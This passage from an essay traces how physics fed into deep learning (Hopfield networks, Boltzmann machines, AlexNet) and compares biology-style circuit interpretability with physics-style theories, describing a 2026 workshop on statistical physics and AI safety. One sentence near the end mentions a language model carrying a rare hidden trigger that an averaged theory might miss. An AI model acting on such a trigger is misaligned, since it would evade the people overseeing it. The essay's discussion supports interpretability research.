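Physics contributed to this history at two points. Backpropagation needs neurons whose output varies smoothly, because a sudden jump has no useful derivative. As Physics Today notes, researchers had already introduced networks of such neurons, and Hopfield's 1984 paper was one source of them. The second contribution was pretraining with restricted Boltzmann machines in 2006.

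Deep networks turned out not to need pretraining with Boltzmann machines. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton used backpropagation from random starting weights to train one on 1.2 million labelled images with two graphics processors, and it won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Graham Taylor, a former student of Hinton's, told Physics Today that graphics processors might have brought deep learning anyway, but that the excitement about Boltzmann machines had attracted new students and ideas. In his Nobel lecture, Hinton called the machines "historical enzymes", meaning that they sped up the development of deep learning but are not part of the result.

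Bialek has every reason to emphasize Hopfield's influence, but he takes a more moderate position than Quanta. He considers large language models very far from both the Hopfield network and the Boltzmann machine, and thinks ChatGPT might have existed without either, though they were part of the history that actually led to it. His position is more convincing. Physicists revived interest in neural networks and helped sustain it, but most of the methods in a language model came from elsewhere.

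The study of circuits inside language models has yet another origin, in work on image classifiers. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI worked out from the weights of one such network how it combines detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies into a detector for cars. They compared their work to the early use of microscopes in biology. They also found that the next layer spreads the information about cars over neurons that mainly detect dogs, an early example of superposition. In 2021 Olah, Nelson Elhage and others at Anthropic applied the same approach to small transformers.

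### Biology or physics as the model for interpretability

Research on circuits still follows the example of biology. Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces how particular features combine to produce particular answers. Researchers with a physicist's approach look instead for a few quantities that describe the whole network, much as pressure and temperature describe a gas without reference to individual molecules.

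In April 2026 PrincInt, an AI safety organization, held its second workshop on statistical physics and AI safety. Sompolinsky spoke about the line from spin glasses to language models, Cengiz Pehlevan about scaling laws, and Blake Bordelon about mean-field limits. Jamie Simon presented *learning mechanics*, a proposed theory that would predict how networks learn, as classical mechanics predicts how objects move. The accompanying paper, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argues that enough pieces already exist to start building such a theory. They include solvable toy models, limits such as infinite width, and regularities that hold across many networks, but nobody has yet combined them into a theory of a real language model.

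The workshop also showed how separate these communities still are. Many participants only partly understood what AI safety research covers, and several planned discussions became lectures. Hopfield is cautious about what physicists can offer now. He told Physics Today that few people work on the biggest questions about neural networks because nobody knows where to start.

Kanaka Rajan, who was interviewed together with Treves, trained in physics and at first preferred the simplest models of the brain. She found that they often failed to match experiments, and that details a physicist would treat as noise mattered a great deal. A theory of language models could fail in the same way if it described only average behavior and so missed, for instance, a rare hidden trigger.

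Bialek suspects that the opposite approach has limits too. He writes that it is nearly impossible to say what a single node of an artificial network does, and that this may be unavoidable if the network's abilities are collective. Superposition offers a less pessimistic explanation for part of the problem, since a feature can have a clear direction even when no single neuron represents it. Some methods already combine the two approaches. At the workshop, Noa Rubin taught participants to use mean-field theory to predict which circuit a network is most likely to learn, and researchers have used susceptibilities to recover an induction circuit already known from other experiments.
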